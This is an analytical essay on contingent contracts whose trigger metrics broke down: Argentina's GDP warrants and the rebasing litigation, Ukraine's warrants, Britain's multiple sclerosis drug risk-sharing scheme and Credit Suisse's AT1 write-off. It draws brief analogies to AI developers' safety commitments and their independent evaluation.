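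Weinstein and colleagues propose a contract term to deal with the closed approval route. If the regulator withdraws the specified route, the buyer must seek any other approval that gives a similar result and isn't significantly harder to get. Based on the trial court's findings, De Novo review would have met that description, and the sellers would probably have kept the $300 million. An AI commitment that names a single test can have the same defect, since developers may stop using that test.

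A substitute clause also requires the parties to agree on an adjudicator, because whether another approval is "similar" is a matter of opinion, while anyone can check whether the FDA has granted a 510(k) clearance. SRS Acquiom (2020) describes a common way for narrow milestones to fail. The buyer changes its development plan, and both sides can see well in advance that the milestone as written will never be met, even though the product continues to gain value. The firm generally advises writing a second milestone into the contract from the start, perhaps with a different payment, for use if the buyer delays or bypasses the first.

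## Argentina's growth-linked debt, where the payer kept the statistics

In December 2001 Argentina stopped paying more than $80 billion of government debt, the largest sovereign default until then. By mid-2002 it owed more than 130% of its annual economic output (GDP). It couldn't resume payments on the old bonds, so it had to persuade creditors to swap them for new ones worth much less. How much less depended partly on how fast the economy would grow, which the two sides disagreed about.

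Picken (2023), the judge in a later lawsuit, recounts the negotiations in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*. The economy ministry expected long-run growth of 3% a year, about the average for the twentieth century. Some creditors expected 4.5% or 5%, which would have let Argentina pay more. To bridge this gap, the government added GDP warrants to the offer, securities that pay only if the economy does better than a set path. The ministry expected the warrants to cost it little because it doubted that growth would stay above 3% for long, while the more optimistic creditors expected to collect.

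The warrants let optimists and pessimists bet on growth, but they also had an advantage that didn't depend on anyone's forecast. Payments came due in good years, when the government could best afford them.

Creditors still took a loss of about 75% on some $94 billion of debt, according to the appeal judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024). Holders of 76% of the debt accepted the exchange in 2005, and a second offer in 2010 raised the share to 91%. After 180 days the warrants separated from the new bonds and traded on their own, so many later owners had taken no part in the negotiations.

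### Three conditions for a payment

The warrants run until 2035, and they pay for a given year only if that year meets three conditions:

- Real GDP (GDP with inflation removed) must be higher than the figure for that year in a table in the contract.
- Real GDP must have grown faster that year than the figures in the table did. The required growth starts at 4.26% for 2005 and settles at 3% from 2015.
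- Total payments over the life of a warrant must not exceed 48% of its face value.

The first draft required only that GDP exceed the level set in the table. The negotiators added the growth condition because, without it, Argentina could have owed payments in years of weak growth once its GDP had risen above the table's figures.

If a year meets the payment conditions, the holders share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeds the figure in the table, measured in that year's prices. Whether Argentina pays therefore depends on growth, but the amount depends on the whole lead the economy has built up since 2005.

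Suppose the table gives 100 for one year and 103 for the next, which is growth of 3%, and actual GDP in the first year is 120. If the economy then grows by 2.9%, it reaches 123.48 and Argentina owes nothing. If it grows by 3.1%, it reaches 123.72, which is 20.72 above the table, and Argentina owes 5% of that, or 1.04. The extra 0.24 of output costs the government more than four times its value. Near the threshold, a government has a strong reason to prefer the lower growth figure.

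INDEC, the statistics agency that produced Argentina's growth figures, came under the economy ministry, which also calculated what the government owed. The ministry's calculations bound the holders of the debt unless they could show bad faith, wilful misconduct or an obvious error. Argentina therefore owed the payments, measured the growth they depended on and made the first decision about how much was due, much like an AI developer that runs its own safety tests.

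Argentina's control of the statistics caused little trouble at first. It paid about $10 billion on the warrants and made no payments for 2009 and 2012, when growth was 0.85% and 1.9%. Nobody in the lawsuit disputed those two years.

### A new base year

To compare output across years, statisticians value each year's goods and services at the prices of one base year. INDEC used 1993. The results become more distorted as the base year ages, because it gives too much weight to industries that have since shrunk and may miss products that didn't exist then. International guidelines recommend a new base every five to ten years. Statisticians can also update their sources and methods when they change the base, so the change can alter measured growth considerably. Argentina's growth for 2008 was 6.76% on the 1993 base and 3.10% on the 2004 base that replaced it.

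Argentina had good reasons to replace its GDP series. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought the old series overstated GDP, and from 2011 it pressed for a new one. In February 2013 it formally censured Argentina over its statistics and threatened to cut off access to IMF lending. In March 2014 INDEC published figures for 2012 and 2013 on the 2004 base. By September its estimate of 2013 growth was 2.93% (revisions in 2016 lowered it to 2.3%), and the ministry put the threshold for payment at 3.22%. In December 2014 Argentina announced it owed nothing for 2013. The year before, the ministry had budgeted for a payment, using projections on the old base.

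The targets were in 1993 prices, so the ministry had to convert them before comparing them with the new figures. The contract defined the conversion factor as GDP for "such Reference Year" in the new prices divided by GDP for that year in 1993 prices. Argentina calculated the factor once, for 2012, and applied it (about 1.80) to every later target, which left the required growth rates unchanged. The holders recalculated it each year and got about 1.77 for 2013. Under their method, the target grew more slowly because the new series showed less growth than the old one.

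| Billions of pesos | 2012 | 2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual GDP, 1993 prices | 468 | 491 | 4.91% |
| Target, 1993 prices | 361 | 373 | 3.22% |
| Actual GDP, 2004 prices | 844 | 869 | 2.93% |
| Target converted Argentina's way | 651 | 672 | 3.22% |
| Target converted the holders' way | 651 | 659 | 1.26% |

The growth rates are calculated from unrounded figures. GDP was far above the target on either reading, so only the growth condition mattered. Growth fell 0.29 percentage points short of that condition on Argentina's reading. The difference was worth €1.33 billion on the euro warrants alone.

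The 4.91% in the table is an estimate. INDEC had published GDP on the old base for the first three quarters of 2013 but not the fourth, and Argentina told the court that it had since destroyed the data needed to calculate the fourth-quarter figure. The holders' expert estimated the missing quarter from INDEC's monthly index of economic activity, which had tracked GDP closely.

This does not prove that Argentina changed the base year to avoid paying. The IMF had demanded the change, and the work had begun about a decade earlier. But the government could choose when to switch to the new base. As Popplewell notes, it could have completed 2013 on the old base and introduced the new one for 2014, and it would then have owed the payment. The holders accused Argentina of bad faith, but Picken declined to rule on this because they had already won on the meaning of the contract.

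### How the English courts read the contract

Four investment firms sued Argentina in London in 2019, since English law governed the euro warrants. Argentina argued that no sensible investor would tie a security to the economy of 1993 for thirty years. It also said that the holders' reading could make a payment due in a recession. Its expert Eduardo Borensztein constructed a scenario in which GDP fell by 10% on the 2004 base but grew by 3.3% on the 1993 base. That 13.3-point gap is almost four times the largest that the holders' statistics expert found between two Argentine series since 1950.

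A better argument for Argentina was that its reading would let everyone know the target in advance, whereas under the holders' reading nobody could calculate it until the year was over. The holders' reading also required someone to keep measuring GDP in 1993 prices, and the experts agreed that no statistical agency had ever kept up an old series in this way.

The holders replied that the two bases show different growth rates, so a fair comparison has to convert the target as well as the result. They also argued that Argentina's reading creates a moral hazard, because the fraction for a single year fixes the targets until the next change of base, and the government picks that year. Argentina answered that English law already forbids a party from using such a power for an improper purpose. Popplewell accepted that this reduces the danger but did not think it removes it, because a government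 may still choose whichever of several legitimate dates costs it least.

The holders won in the High Court in April 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in June 2024. Popplewell thought Argentina's version might be the better design in several respects, but the contract didn't contain it. "Such Reference Year" could only mean the year in question. The contract also required "constant 1993 prices" however many times the base changed, and Argentina's reading would have required the court to rewrite those words after a second change. Guillermo Nielsen, the finance secretary who had led the 2005 restructuring, had said publicly in 2014 that by his calculation the threshold was about 1.38% and Argentina should have paid.

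The Delaware judges in the Auris case also refused to go beyond the contract's wording. Their literal reading saved the payer $300 million, while the literal reading of the warrants cost Argentina more than four times as much. Both contracts named a metric that a public agency later abandoned. Unlike the Auris agreement, which had no rule for a closed approval route, the warrants included an awkward rule for converting the metric.

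Picken also ordered Argentina to keep applying the yearly adjustment, which means producing GDP figures in 1993 prices for as long as the warrants last. Borensztein had himself proposed something similar in a 2004 paper with Paolo Mauro, which suggested basing payments on GDP as estimated at a fixed date and ignoring later revisions. That same year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments could keep a separate GDP series using the old method until such contracts expired.

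Collecting the money has been slow. Mondaq reported that Argentina had to place about €310 million, roughly 20% of the judgment, in escrow before its appeal could be heard. In October 2024 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, which left Argentina 45 days to pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024). If Argentina missed the deadline, it faced enforcement and the loss of the deposit, by then reported as $334 million in the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*.

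Maza (2026) reported in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* that the matter was still open in June 2026. Argentina had just settled with two other creditors, a step the IMF had wanted before talks on the London judgment resumed. The following month Sebastián Maril, who comments on Argentina's court cases, said in Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026) that the euro warrants were no longer a legal problem but a debt the country had to finance. By then the payment was more than eleven years late.

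### The same warrants in New York

Argentina had also issued dollar warrants under New York law, on essentially the same terms. Aurelius Capital and other hedge funds began suing over these in 2019, but the court never ruled on the base year. Bloomberg News' *Argentina Defeats Hedge Fund Suits Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2024) reports that Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the cases because of the contract's "no-action clause", which required investors to meet five conditions before suing. One condition was that the owners of at least 25% of the securities send a written request to the trustee, the bank that acts for all the holders.

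The clause made an exception for holders claiming "principal" or "interest". In London, Picken had applied this exception to payments on the warrants, because the warrants pay nothing else and the exception would otherwise have been useless to their holders. In *Argentine GDP-Linked Securities Litigation* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit read nearly identical wording the opposite way, reasoning that money owed only if an economy grows is neither the repayment of a loan nor a charge for one. The holders' right to sue in their own name therefore depended on which court they were in.

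In September 2025 Preska let the trustee's own case go ahead but removed the hedge funds from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025). The complaint alleged at least $5 billion in missed payments, but she dismissed the trustee's claims for 2014 to 2016, according to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. In January 2026 Aurelius and other funds sued again and said that they had now met the conditions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026).

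### Ukraine's larger promise

Ukraine's 2015 debt restructuring cut creditors' principal by 20% and gave them GDP warrants without the sudden jump in payments that Argentina's had. The warrants pay nothing for growth up to 3%, then 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of any growth above 4%. In an economy of $200 billion, growth of 3.1% would cost the government about $30 million and growth of 4% about $300 million. A small error in the statistics therefore changes the payment only slightly.

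But growth of 7% in the same economy would cost about $2.7 billion for that one year, and a country recovering from a disaster can easily grow that fast for several years. Ukraine's warrants covered growth until 2038, but a cap of 1% of GDP applied only to payments up to 2025. Unlike Argentina's warrants, they had no limit on total payments.

Ukraine's level condition was also weak. GDP had to exceed a fixed $125.4 billion, whereas the threshold in Argentina's table rose every year. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 29% in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and grew by more than 5% in 2023. That partial rebound triggered a payment of more than $600 million, though the country was still much poorer than before the invasion. This was a trigger error, because the warrants were supposed to pay creditors when Ukraine prospered.

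Holders of Ukraine's warrants agreed in 2022 to postpone a payment. Ukraine then missed a larger payment due in June 2025, and that December holders agreed to exchange the warrants, which had a face value of about $2.6 billion, for ordinary bonds. The exchange removed the risk of very large payments, but the government had to replace a contingent debt with a fixed one.

### What investors charge for a contingent promise

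The IMF staff paper *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for Sovereigns* (2017) concluded that debt linked to a country's fortunes could give governments more room in a crisis, but warned about unreliable data, moral hazard and the extra return investors might demand. *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments* (Igan, Kim and Levy, 2021) estimated that extra return for warrants issued by Argentina, Greece and Ukraine, and found that it was high and didn't fade with time. Part of it compensated investors for holding securities that were hard to resell. To explain why it rose and fell with the economy, the paper proposed a model in which investors dislike risks whose odds they can't judge.

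This extra return can cancel the whole gain from a difference in forecasts. Suppose creditors expect a warrant to pay 100 in ten years and the government expects 50. If both discount the future at 8% a year, the warrant is worth 46 to the creditors and costs the government 23, so both gain at any price in between. If the creditors instead require 16% because the security is unfamiliar and its issuer controls the data, they also value it at 23, and the government gains nothing by offering it. A trustworthy metric therefore benefits the payer too, since creditors will give up more in exchange for the promise.

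Newer deals have moved away from yearly growth tests. Sri Lanka's 2024 restructuring included bonds whose payments adjust once, based on the country's average GDP in dollars from 2025 to 2027. Averaging over three years reduces the benefit of shifting output from one year to another. Payments can fall as well as rise, so creditors share the losses if the economy does worse than expected. A second test, based on real growth, prevents a stronger currency alone from triggering higher payments.

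Zambia, which also restructured its debt in 2024, issued a bond with two possible schedules. In the basic case it pays 0.5% interest and falls due in the 2050s. If the country's finances improve enough, the interest rises to as much as 7.5% and repayment moves forward to the 2030s. This happens if either exports and government revenue exceed the IMF's projections, or the IMF and World Bank upgrade their assessment of how much debt Zambia can carry. Under the second trigger outsiders make the decision, though they still rely partly on Zambia's own statistics. The two schedules are also far enough apart that a small difference in the results could greatly change what Zambia has to pay, as it did in Argentina.

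## Britain's price deal for multiple sclerosis drugs

In 2002 Britain's health departments signed a contract with the makers of four multiple sclerosis drugs. The price depended on how disabled thousands of patients would have become without treatment. Nobody could observe this, whereas Argentina and its creditors had official growth figures to argue about.

Multiple sclerosis (MS) usually disables people over decades. Most patients begin with a relapsing-remitting phase, in which attacks come and go. In the 1990s manufacturers tested three versions of interferon beta (Avonex, Betaferon and Rebif) and glatiramer acetate (Copaxone) in trials of two to three years. The drugs reduced relapses by about 30%. The evidence that they slowed disability was weaker, and the trials were too short to show whether any benefit lasted.

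The National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether treatments are worth their price. It compares them by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health or the equivalent. A drug that costs £8,000 a year and raises a patient's quality of life by a fifth of full health costs £40,000 per QALY. Most of the treatments NICE had approved cost £30,000 per QALY or less. In January 2002 it used a twenty-year model built at the University of Sheffield and concluded that the MS drugs cost too much for their benefit. They might be good value if their early effect on disability lasted, but nobody could yet show that it would.

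The manufacturers were more optimistic. Under the contract in the Department of Health's *Cost effective provision of disease modifying therapies for people with multiple sclerosis* (2002), joining did not mean they accepted the Sheffield model as valid. Each company still agreed to a target, generally that its drug would keep slowing disability at the rate seen in the trials. If a drug was cheap enough to be good value with a smaller effect, the smaller effect became its target. A company that believed its drug would meet the target expected to keep its price, and the NHS would pay less if the effect faded.

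### How disability would set the price

The contract allowed a cost of up to £36,000 per QALY, above NICE's usual range, partly because the Sheffield model left out the severity of relapses and possible savings on social care. Three of the four manufacturers cut their UK prices at the start, according to the Department of Health's *Equality Impact Screening Assessment*. A year's treatment then cost between £5,823 for Copaxone and £8,942 for the higher dose of Rebif. The department expected 7,500 to 9,000 patients in England and Wales to qualify, at a cost of about £50 million a year, and planned to monitor 5,500 to 7,000 of them. Ministers legally required local NHS bodies to pay for every eligible patient's treatment.

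Doctors would score each monitored patient once a year on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 (no disability) to 10 (death from MS). At a score of 6 a patient needs a stick to walk 100 metres. Analysts would convert the scores into an average loss of quality of life and compare it with two predictions from the model, one for untreated patients and one for patients whose drug was meeting its target. The expected benefit was the gap between the two predictions, and the actual benefit was the gap between the untreated prediction and the observed loss.

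shortfall = (expected benefit − actual benefit) ÷ expected benefit

Reviews would take place every two years for ten years. If the shortfall exceeded 20% at the first review, or 10% at any later one, the drug's price would fall enough to bring its cost back to £36,000 per QALY.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, the predicted loss without treatment. In an invented example, a drug has a target of preventing 30% of that loss, and treated patients actually lose 7.5 units of quality of life.

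| Predicted loss without treatment | Expected benefit | Actual benefit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.5 | None |

With a baseline of 10, the company would keep its price at the two-year review but not at a later one. If the baseline were 10% lower, the price would fall by roughly 40%, and if the baseline were 10% higher, the price would not fall at all. The patients' health is the same in all three rows.

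The scheme's baseline came from about 1,000 patients in Ontario, followed for an average of 25 years. The contract let the parties discuss adjustments if early checks on these data revealed problems, but it named no substitute baseline. A panel would rule on price changes. It had an independent chair, a statistician, and one member each for the MS charities, the neurologists, the health departments and the drug industry. A company that rejected a ruling would count as having left the scheme and would have to repay what it owed for any shortfall.

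### A first result that looked worse than no treatment

The two-year results came out in December 2009 in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009), which studied patients with relapsing-remitting MS who had started treatment at 70 centres between May 2002 and April 2005. The shortfall was 113%. Anything above 100% means the treated patients did worse than the model predicted for untreated patients. In the example above, a shortfall of 113% would be a loss of 10.4 against a baseline of 10.

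But the result depended heavily on the method, and under other reasonable assumptions the shortfall ranged from 156% to −72%, where a negative shortfall means that the drugs did better than their target. The Ontario researchers had smoothed their records so that a patient's disability could stay the same or get worse but never improve. In early data from the British scheme, however, *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) found that scores had on average worsened for 1,195 patients and improved for 913. To match the Ontario records, the analysts applied a "no improvement" rule to the British scores. When they used the raw starting scores instead, the shortfall went from 113% to −72%.

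Much of the data was also missing. Sheila Bird, a statistician who had sat on the NICE committee that rejected the drugs, pointed out in Straight Statistics' *Desperate Hubris* that only 1,479 of the 3,686 patients in the main analysis had a valid score for the second year. The 156% figure came from filling in the missing scores as if patients had kept worsening at their first-year rate.

Boggild and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were good value. Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5* reports that the committee in charge likewise thought it "premature at this stage" to change any prices. It adds that, under the scheme's formula, the companies would have had to pay the NHS for using their drugs.

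The committee reasonably declined to base prices on a number that could be either 113% or −72%, but leaving them unchanged made the NHS bear the whole cost of the uncertainty. The contract had no rule for what the NHS should pay after an inconclusive review, but it had a suitable one for another situation. If a company wanted a target based on evidence that NICE had not accepted, the NHS would start by paying a lower price and raise it only if patients did well. The parties could have agreed to something similar for inconclusive reviews, such as holding back part of each payment until they had a usable analysis.

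Later reviews were also delayed. In December 2011 the Department of Health sent NHS bodies a letter, *Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme*, reminding them of their duty to fund the drugs. The letter said that the scheme's advisers had not yet analysed the four-year data. By then the centres had almost finished collecting the six-year data.

### A new comparison group

The scheme's advisers wanted to replace the Ontario patients with untreated patients from a British Columbia database, according to *The Risk Sharing Scheme for Disease Modifying Therapies in MS* (2010), a leaflet the four manufacturers sponsored. The Scientific Advisory Group, which approved the analysis plan, consisted of four academics: Richard Lilford (chair), Pelham Barton, Yoav Ben-Shlomo and Richard Gray. The companies, the Department of Health, NICE and the charity MS Trust sent observers.

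The analysts also added a second statistical model. The original type, a Markov model, uses the chance that a patient with a given disability score will move to another score within a year, regardless of the patient's earlier scores. The new multilevel model fits a curve to each patient's disability over time, so it can allow for people who decline at different speeds.

Both models produced favourable results at six years. Duddy and Palace explain in *The UK Risk-Sharing Scheme for interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* that the drugs had to reduce the predicted loss of quality of life by 38% to be worth their price. Among 4,137 patients with relapsing-remitting MS, the drugs reduced it by about 42%.

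The ten-year results were weaker. *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (Palace, Duddy and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,862 treated patients, followed for an average of 8.7 years, with 978 patients from British Columbia who had met similar criteria between 1980 and 1995. Treated patients took about four years longer to need a walking stick. The drugs slowed the rise in disability scores by 28% in the multilevel model but by only 7% in the Markov model, or 24% once the analysts let the Markov model's probabilities change over time. The models' estimates of how much the drugs reduced the loss of quality of life were much closer, at 23% or 24%.

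The benefit also shrank as the years passed. The multilevel model gave these results for patients who had relapsing-remitting MS at the start, the group whose outcomes were supposed to determine the price:

| Years since starting treatment | Reduction in disability progression | Reduction in lost quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 72% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% |
| 6 | 37% | 38% |
| 8 | 31% | 26% |
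| 10 | 31% | 24% |

The first row covers the same two years as the earlier analysis, in which the drugs had seemed worse than no treatment. The two analyses differed mainly in their comparison group and in how the analysts treated the scores, though they also did not use exactly the same patients.

The last row suggests that NICE was right to doubt whether the early effect would last. Palace and colleagues don't compare this result with a price target. If the drugs still had to reduce the loss by about 38%, a reduction of 24% would fall short by 37%, and the Markov model's figure for these patients, 31%, would fall short by 18%. Both shortfalls are well outside the 10% tolerance.

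One reason to be wary of the new baseline is that the advisers chose it after the old one had produced a result that embarrassed every party to the contract. Another is that its records stop more than six years before the scheme began. Pickin and colleagues cited evidence that MS may be becoming milder, in which case a comparison with older records would make the drugs look better than they are. Palace and colleagues reply that recent patients in British Columbia and Wales show no such trend, and that their model accurately predicted how untreated Welsh patients fared. Their estimate of the drugs' effect after two years, 0.22 points on the disability scale, is also close to the 0.25 points found when researchers pooled the randomised trials. These checks make the new baseline far more credible than the old one, but they should have been done before any prices depended on the results.

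A randomised trial would have avoided the problem by creating its own untreated group. Bird argued in December 2009 that the government should have paid for one, with patients randomly chosen to get the drugs from the NHS. Pickin and colleagues had written earlier that year that many patients and doctors would have refused to take part, because the drugs were known to reduce relapses, and that the companies would not accept a trial comparing one drug with another. Bird's proposal was probably more practical before the scheme began, when NICE had just advised against funding the drugs for anyone. Once ministers had guaranteed them to every eligible patient, an untreated group was no longer possible.

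### Whether the scheme was a costly failure

The harshest criticism came in the *BMJ* in June 2010, before the better results. The health economist James Raftery estimated the cost at £50 million a year, or perhaps twice that, and thought the scheme might be the most expensive publicly funded health study anywhere. *Continuing the multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme is unjustified* (McCabe, Chilcott and colleagues, 2010) challenged the reasons for leaving prices unchanged. Six of its authors had helped build the Sheffield model, so their reputations were also at stake. Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *£250m “wasted on ineffective drugs”* reported the experts' verdict as a "costly failure".

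The critics also objected to who ran the scheme. The MS Trust owned the data and managed the contract with the company that analysed it. The Trust had also campaigned for the NHS to fund the drugs and had appealed against NICE's decision, and McCabe and colleagues blamed this arrangement for the slow results. The local NHS bodies that paid for the drugs had no seat on the advisory group. The study's two clinical leads had accepted support from all four manufacturers to attend conferences, and another author was a Department of Health official who had helped negotiate the scheme. The Sheffield researchers who ran the monitoring at first did not bid to continue, because they were unhappy with the terms on data access and publication rights. Pickin and colleagues, most of whom came from that team, concluded that such schemes work only if the research is independent of the parties, a condition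 that applies equally to outside evaluators of AI models.

Outsiders also could not check an individual drug's price. Prices were supposed to change drug by drug, but the contract included a presumption against publishing a single product's results without its maker's consent. Pickin and colleagues labelled the four drugs w, x, y and z.

The neurologist Alastair Compston, who defended the scheme, accepted that the first results were "resoundingly negative". Neil Scolding, another neurologist, argued that they deserved little weight because the study had no randomisation or blinding, relied on historical patients for comparison and used a poor measure of disability. Those criticisms are fair, but nearly all of them also apply to the later, favourable results.

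The Department of Health pointed instead to what patients had gained. By 2010, about 12,000 people were receiving the drugs at more than 70 specialist centres, and the number of specialist MS nurses had grown to over 200, many in posts the scheme helped fund. According to the MS Trust's *The Risk Sharing Scheme* (2018), until the mid-1990s people described the care of MS patients as "diagnose and adios". These gains in care are the best argument for the scheme, though the government could have paid for nurses and clinics without tying them to a pricing formula.

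Given the later results, the critics were probably wrong to call the drugs useless, but they were right that the pricing mechanism failed its first test. The failure also affected other medicines, because NICE later judged newer MS drugs against these four. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* reports Raftery's complaint that this compared new drugs with ones NICE itself had found to be poor value.

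### What later drug contracts have achieved

Many countries now use contracts of this kind, but payers have generally recovered little money through them. In *Financial Outcomes of Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in Italy*, Trotta, Guerrizio and colleagues (2023) found that the median payback under Italian deals from 2019 to 2021 was 3.8% of spending on the drug. "Managed entry agreement" covers plain discounts and spending caps as well as payment by results. A low payback doesn't prove that the contracts were badly designed, since it might also mean that the drugs worked. But Trotta and colleagues concluded that the agreements did little to control spending.

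Health services tend to prefer the simpler deals, mainly because payment by results requires someone to track patients' outcomes and protect their records, according to *Expanding access to high-cost medicines under the Universal Health Coverage scheme*, a review of practice in Thailand. *Ticagrelor versus clopidogrel for recurrent myocardial infarction*, which concerns an American contract for a heart drug, reports that outcome-based deals have changed payment less than experts hoped, and lists secrecy and the difficulty of measuring meaningful outcomes among the obstacles. These deals remain common for rare diseases, where the evidence is often limited when a drug goes on sale. Blonda, Facey and colleagues (2025), in *OP81 Outcome-Based Managed Entry Agreements For Rare Disease Therapies*, counted 57 rare-disease drugs with outcome-based contracts in Belgium between 2012 and 2024.

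Some newer contracts avoid the baseline problem by tying payment to each patient's outcome. The maker of Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, offers a rebate if a patient fails an eyesight test 30 to 90 days after treatment or at 30 months, as *Towards ethical drug pricing* describes. German insurers receive a rebate when a patient dies after treatment with Kymriah, a cell therapy for cancer. These contracts need no comparison group, because the parties agree in advance on the result that counts as failure. But the maker may owe money for a patient whom no drug could have helped, or keep its full price for one who would have done well anyway.

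The newer contracts can be as hard for outsiders to check as the MS scheme was. Italy pays for Kymriah in three instalments, at the infusion and then after 6 and 12 months, if the patient's results are good enough. *How are health technology assessment bodies responding to the assessment challenges* lists the measure used to judge those results as unknown, because the agreement is confidential.

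## Credit Suisse's contingent bonds and the trigger that never fired

Contingent convertible bonds pay interest like other debt, but if the bank's capital falls below a stated ratio, the bank writes them off or turns them into shares. Banks publish their capital ratios every quarter, so anyone can check the metric, whereas Italy's Kymriah contract is confidential. The bonds are contingent commitments among a bank, its investors and its regulator. The regulator fears a failure and wants someone other than taxpayers to bear the losses. Investors who think a failure is unlikely expect to collect high interest and get their money back.

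Regulators turned to these bonds after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks' capital had absorbed too little of the losses, so governments had to rescue the banks with public money, according to *Loss Absorbency of Additional Tier 1 Capital Instruments under Basel III*, from SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has assets of 100, owes its depositors 85 and has issued contingent bonds worth 5. The remaining 10 is equity, the shareholders' stake. The bank must write off the bonds if equity falls below 7% of assets. It then loses 4 on bad loans.

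| | At the start | After the loss | After the write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Deposits | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Contingent bonds | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Equity | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 10% | 6.3% | 11.5% |

The write-off restores the ratio, but it brings in no cash. It also gives the shareholders 5 that used to belong to the bondholders, although the shareholders owned the bank when it made the bad loans. If the bonds became shares instead, the old shareholders would split the 11 with the bondholders.

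If instead the bank makes no losses but depositors withdraw 30 in cash, assets fall to 70 and deposits to 55. Equity is still 10, so the ratio rises to 14.3%. In practice, regulators weight each asset by its risk and give cash a weight of zero, so the withdrawals would leave the ratio unchanged. A bank can therefore lose depositors very fast without getting closer to the trigger, until it runs short of cash and has to sell other assets at a loss.

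### Two kinds of trigger in one contract

Credit Suisse's bonds had a numerical trigger, which Swiss rules set at 7% of risk-weighted assets, and a "viability event", which covered cases such as extraordinary government support. A numerical trigger is predictable, and officials can't delay it, but it responds only to what the number measures. A viability event can respond to anything that threatens the bank, but someone has to judge whether it has happened, and investors can't know that judgment in advance.

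Credit Suisse had alienated its clients through years of scandals and losses. Depositors withdrew 1.6 billion francs on 13 March 2023, 2.7 billion the next day and 13.2 billion the day after, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. On 15 March the Swiss central bank and the financial regulator, FINMA, announced that the bank met all its capital and liquidity requirements. The announcement was true, but the withdrawals sped up.

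The bank was reporting a capital ratio of 14%, twice the trigger. The Swiss National Bank's *Financial Stability Report 2023* (2023) shows that at the end of March, after the write-off, Credit Suisse had 49.4 billion francs of equity against risk-weighted assets of 244 billion. About 33 billion of that equity didn't come from the cancelled bonds. The trigger would have fired at about 17 billion, so on this rough estimate the bank could have lost about another 16 billion francs before reaching it.

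FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports that on Sunday 19 March, Credit Suisse's treasury department estimated that the bank needed about 100 billion francs in cash to start the week safely. That evening the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse. The government guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans to Credit Suisse. It also agreed to cover up to 9 billion of UBS's losses on some of the acquired assets, though UBS would bear the first 5 billion. By the end of the month, the central bank's support had reached 168 billion.

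FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its contingent bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. The newest, issued nine months earlier, paid 9.75% a year. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received compensation and these bondholders got nothing.

### What counted as government support

Four days later, FINMA (2023) gave two reasons for the order. The first was that the guaranteed loans were extraordinary government support, so a viability event had occurred. The second was that the government had amended an emergency ordinance on the day of the rescue to let FINMA order such write-offs.

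About 3,000 bondholders appealed FINMA's order, in some 360 cases. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in a test case and revoked the order. According to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the court found that no viability event had occurred, because the bank had enough capital and the state's help provided only liquidity, with no direct effect on its equity. In the order, parts of which the Financial Times published, FINMA had argued that the funding directly improved both liquidity and capital, according to City AM's *Credit Suisse AT1 bondholders force Swiss regulator to publish wipeout decree*.

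The court also found that the order lacked an adequate legal basis. Cancelling the bonds seriously interfered with property rights, so it required a clear statute, and the parts of the banking law that FINMA cited were too vague. It held that the amendment to the ordinance was itself unconstitutional, partly because it went beyond the government's emergency powers.

The court's reading of the contract makes some economic sense. Writing off bonds fixes a shortage of capital, but Credit Suisse was short of cash. The authorities had also weakened their case by announcing, four days before the write-off, that the bank's capital was adequate. FINMA's best reply is that the bonds were also supposed to keep taxpayers from bearing all the risk of a rescue, and taxpayers had just guaranteed 109 billion francs. But if that was the purpose, the contract could have made any federally guaranteed loan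 trigger a write-off. Such a term would have required very little judgement, because anyone can check whether a government has guaranteed a loan.

### The litigation in late 2026

FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS appealed too. The Federal Administrative Court then put the other cases on hold (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025) and has not yet decided whether anyone must reverse the write-off. The Supreme Court has suspended the lower court's ruling for now, so the bonds remain cancelled (IISD, *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off*, 2026). By January 2026 bondholders had also brought two claims against Switzerland under investment treaties, and the government had reportedly received at least nine notices of further disputes.

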